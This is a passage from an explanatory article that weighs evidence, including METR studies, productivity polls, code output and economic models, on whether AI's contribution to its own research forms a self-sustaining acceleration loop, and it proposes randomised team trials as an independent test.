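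METR also lists reasons its figure could be wrong. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in AI's general ability. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

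Estimates of how much faster individual researchers work are higher still. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a company doesn't progress 12 times as fast just because each person works 12 times as fast. For example, researchers may all have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

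Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the amount of code instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research. If coding and all other research work were equally important and output grew with the square root of their product, eight times as much code would raise output 2.8-fold. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, and a researcher's output more than doubled in all of them. He assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which may overstate AI's effect. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

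### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures into an estimate of the whole loop. Software efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have the staff and chips that companies put into research, which makes *r* about 1. They also estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity, so each point would have to raise it by at least 15%. They estimate that each point raises it by about 9%, based on what AI engineers report about their own speed.

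A loop of this strength speeds up progress but is too weak to sustain itself. At 9% per point, doubling software efficiency gives only about 0.6 of a doubling in research effort. With *r* at 1, that effort produces another 0.6 of a doubling in efficiency, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 doublings, including the first. If staff and chips kept growing at their usual rate, progress would therefore settle at about 2.5 times its pace without AI's help. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is compatible with a loop that would fade if the company stopped growing.

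The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which software efficiency rises tenfold a year. That would make *r* about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. But companies' total research effort may also have grown faster than the assumed threefold a year. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has grown fivefold a year, *r* falls to about 0.7 and the threshold rises to about 23%. The 9% figure also comes from engineers' own reports and would be lower if they overestimate their speed.

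Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has not yet begun a self-sustaining acceleration, which is reasonable, but only as a rough guess. They think AI's effect on the speed of its own development has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Naam is more sceptical, and estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas going from 9% to 15% takes an increase of only about two-thirds. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's argument that AI automates only short pieces of research, that each improvement is harder to find than the last, and that further progress needs exponentially more money and chips. Naam also saw no sign that the rate of progress had kept climbing.

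That last point fitted the public data when Naam published it in September, and OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year still mostly supports it. METR's study has weakened it for Anthropic, but METR measured only one rise from an old rate to a new one. For the loop to sustain itself, the rate would have to keep rising, and a year of data is too short to show whether it will.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the best argument on the other side. According to Noahpinion, Patel thinks AI research is a lot like mathematics, where AI went from useless to superhuman within a few years. Both fields have many fairly easy improvements that nobody has had the patience to find, and a tireless machine could go through them all.

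One outside test shows that this hadn't happened by early 2026, even on a task that suits AI well. In a timed contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. People would have gained about 4% for that money, but the models made only small contributions. Newer models may well do better, but they would also need better judgement than the agents in Kirgis's experiment, which failed to recognise that their research was weak.

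A paper of 28 September 2026 shows that people outside AI companies are also concerned about the loop. Its many signatories include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It mentions tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could automate research projects that last months. OpenAI's agents still fail about two-thirds of tasks that take four to eight hours. If their 50% horizon doubled every five months, it would grow from 140 minutes in October 2026 to only about 40 hours by mid-2028. The extrapolations therefore require either much faster progress or tasks that suit AI better than OpenAI's everyday research does.

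Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce AGI soon. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve software from the broad ones that most jobs need. A program can measure whether a change makes training faster, so AI can practise this kind of research just as it practises mathematics. The loop could make AI extremely good at optimising code while remaining poor at managing a hospital ward.

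### What an independent test would need

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from companies that chose what to measure and what to publish. They want to impress investors, and they may also want regulators to think the research is under control. Even honest staff can be wrong. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports and objected to the small sample, the coarse answers and how Anthropic had framed the questions. It concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk.

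Randomised trials don't rely on people's impressions, but they have become hard to run. In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later trial, returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but METR (2026) couldn't rule out that AI made no difference to either group. METR thinks the true gain may be much larger because the trial left out some of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

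A company could reduce this problem by letting every research team use AI, but randomly giving some teams its newest model and others a model from six months earlier. Each team would have the same number of people and chips. The experiment would measure how much a better model adds to research, which the loop depends on. Outsiders would need to choose the measure of success, such as the computing power a team needs to train a model to a fixed score on private tests. Some of those tests should cover work that a program can't mark, to show whether any acceleration is limited to work that can be marked automatically.

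The outsiders would also need the right to publish the company's figures for staff, chips and spending, because growth in any of these can be mistaken for a contribution from AI. If teams with fixed resources improved their software faster with each better model, for several generations of models, the loop would be sustaining itself. If their progress slowed despite the better models, the company's growing resources would be the more likely cause of the acceleration that METR found.
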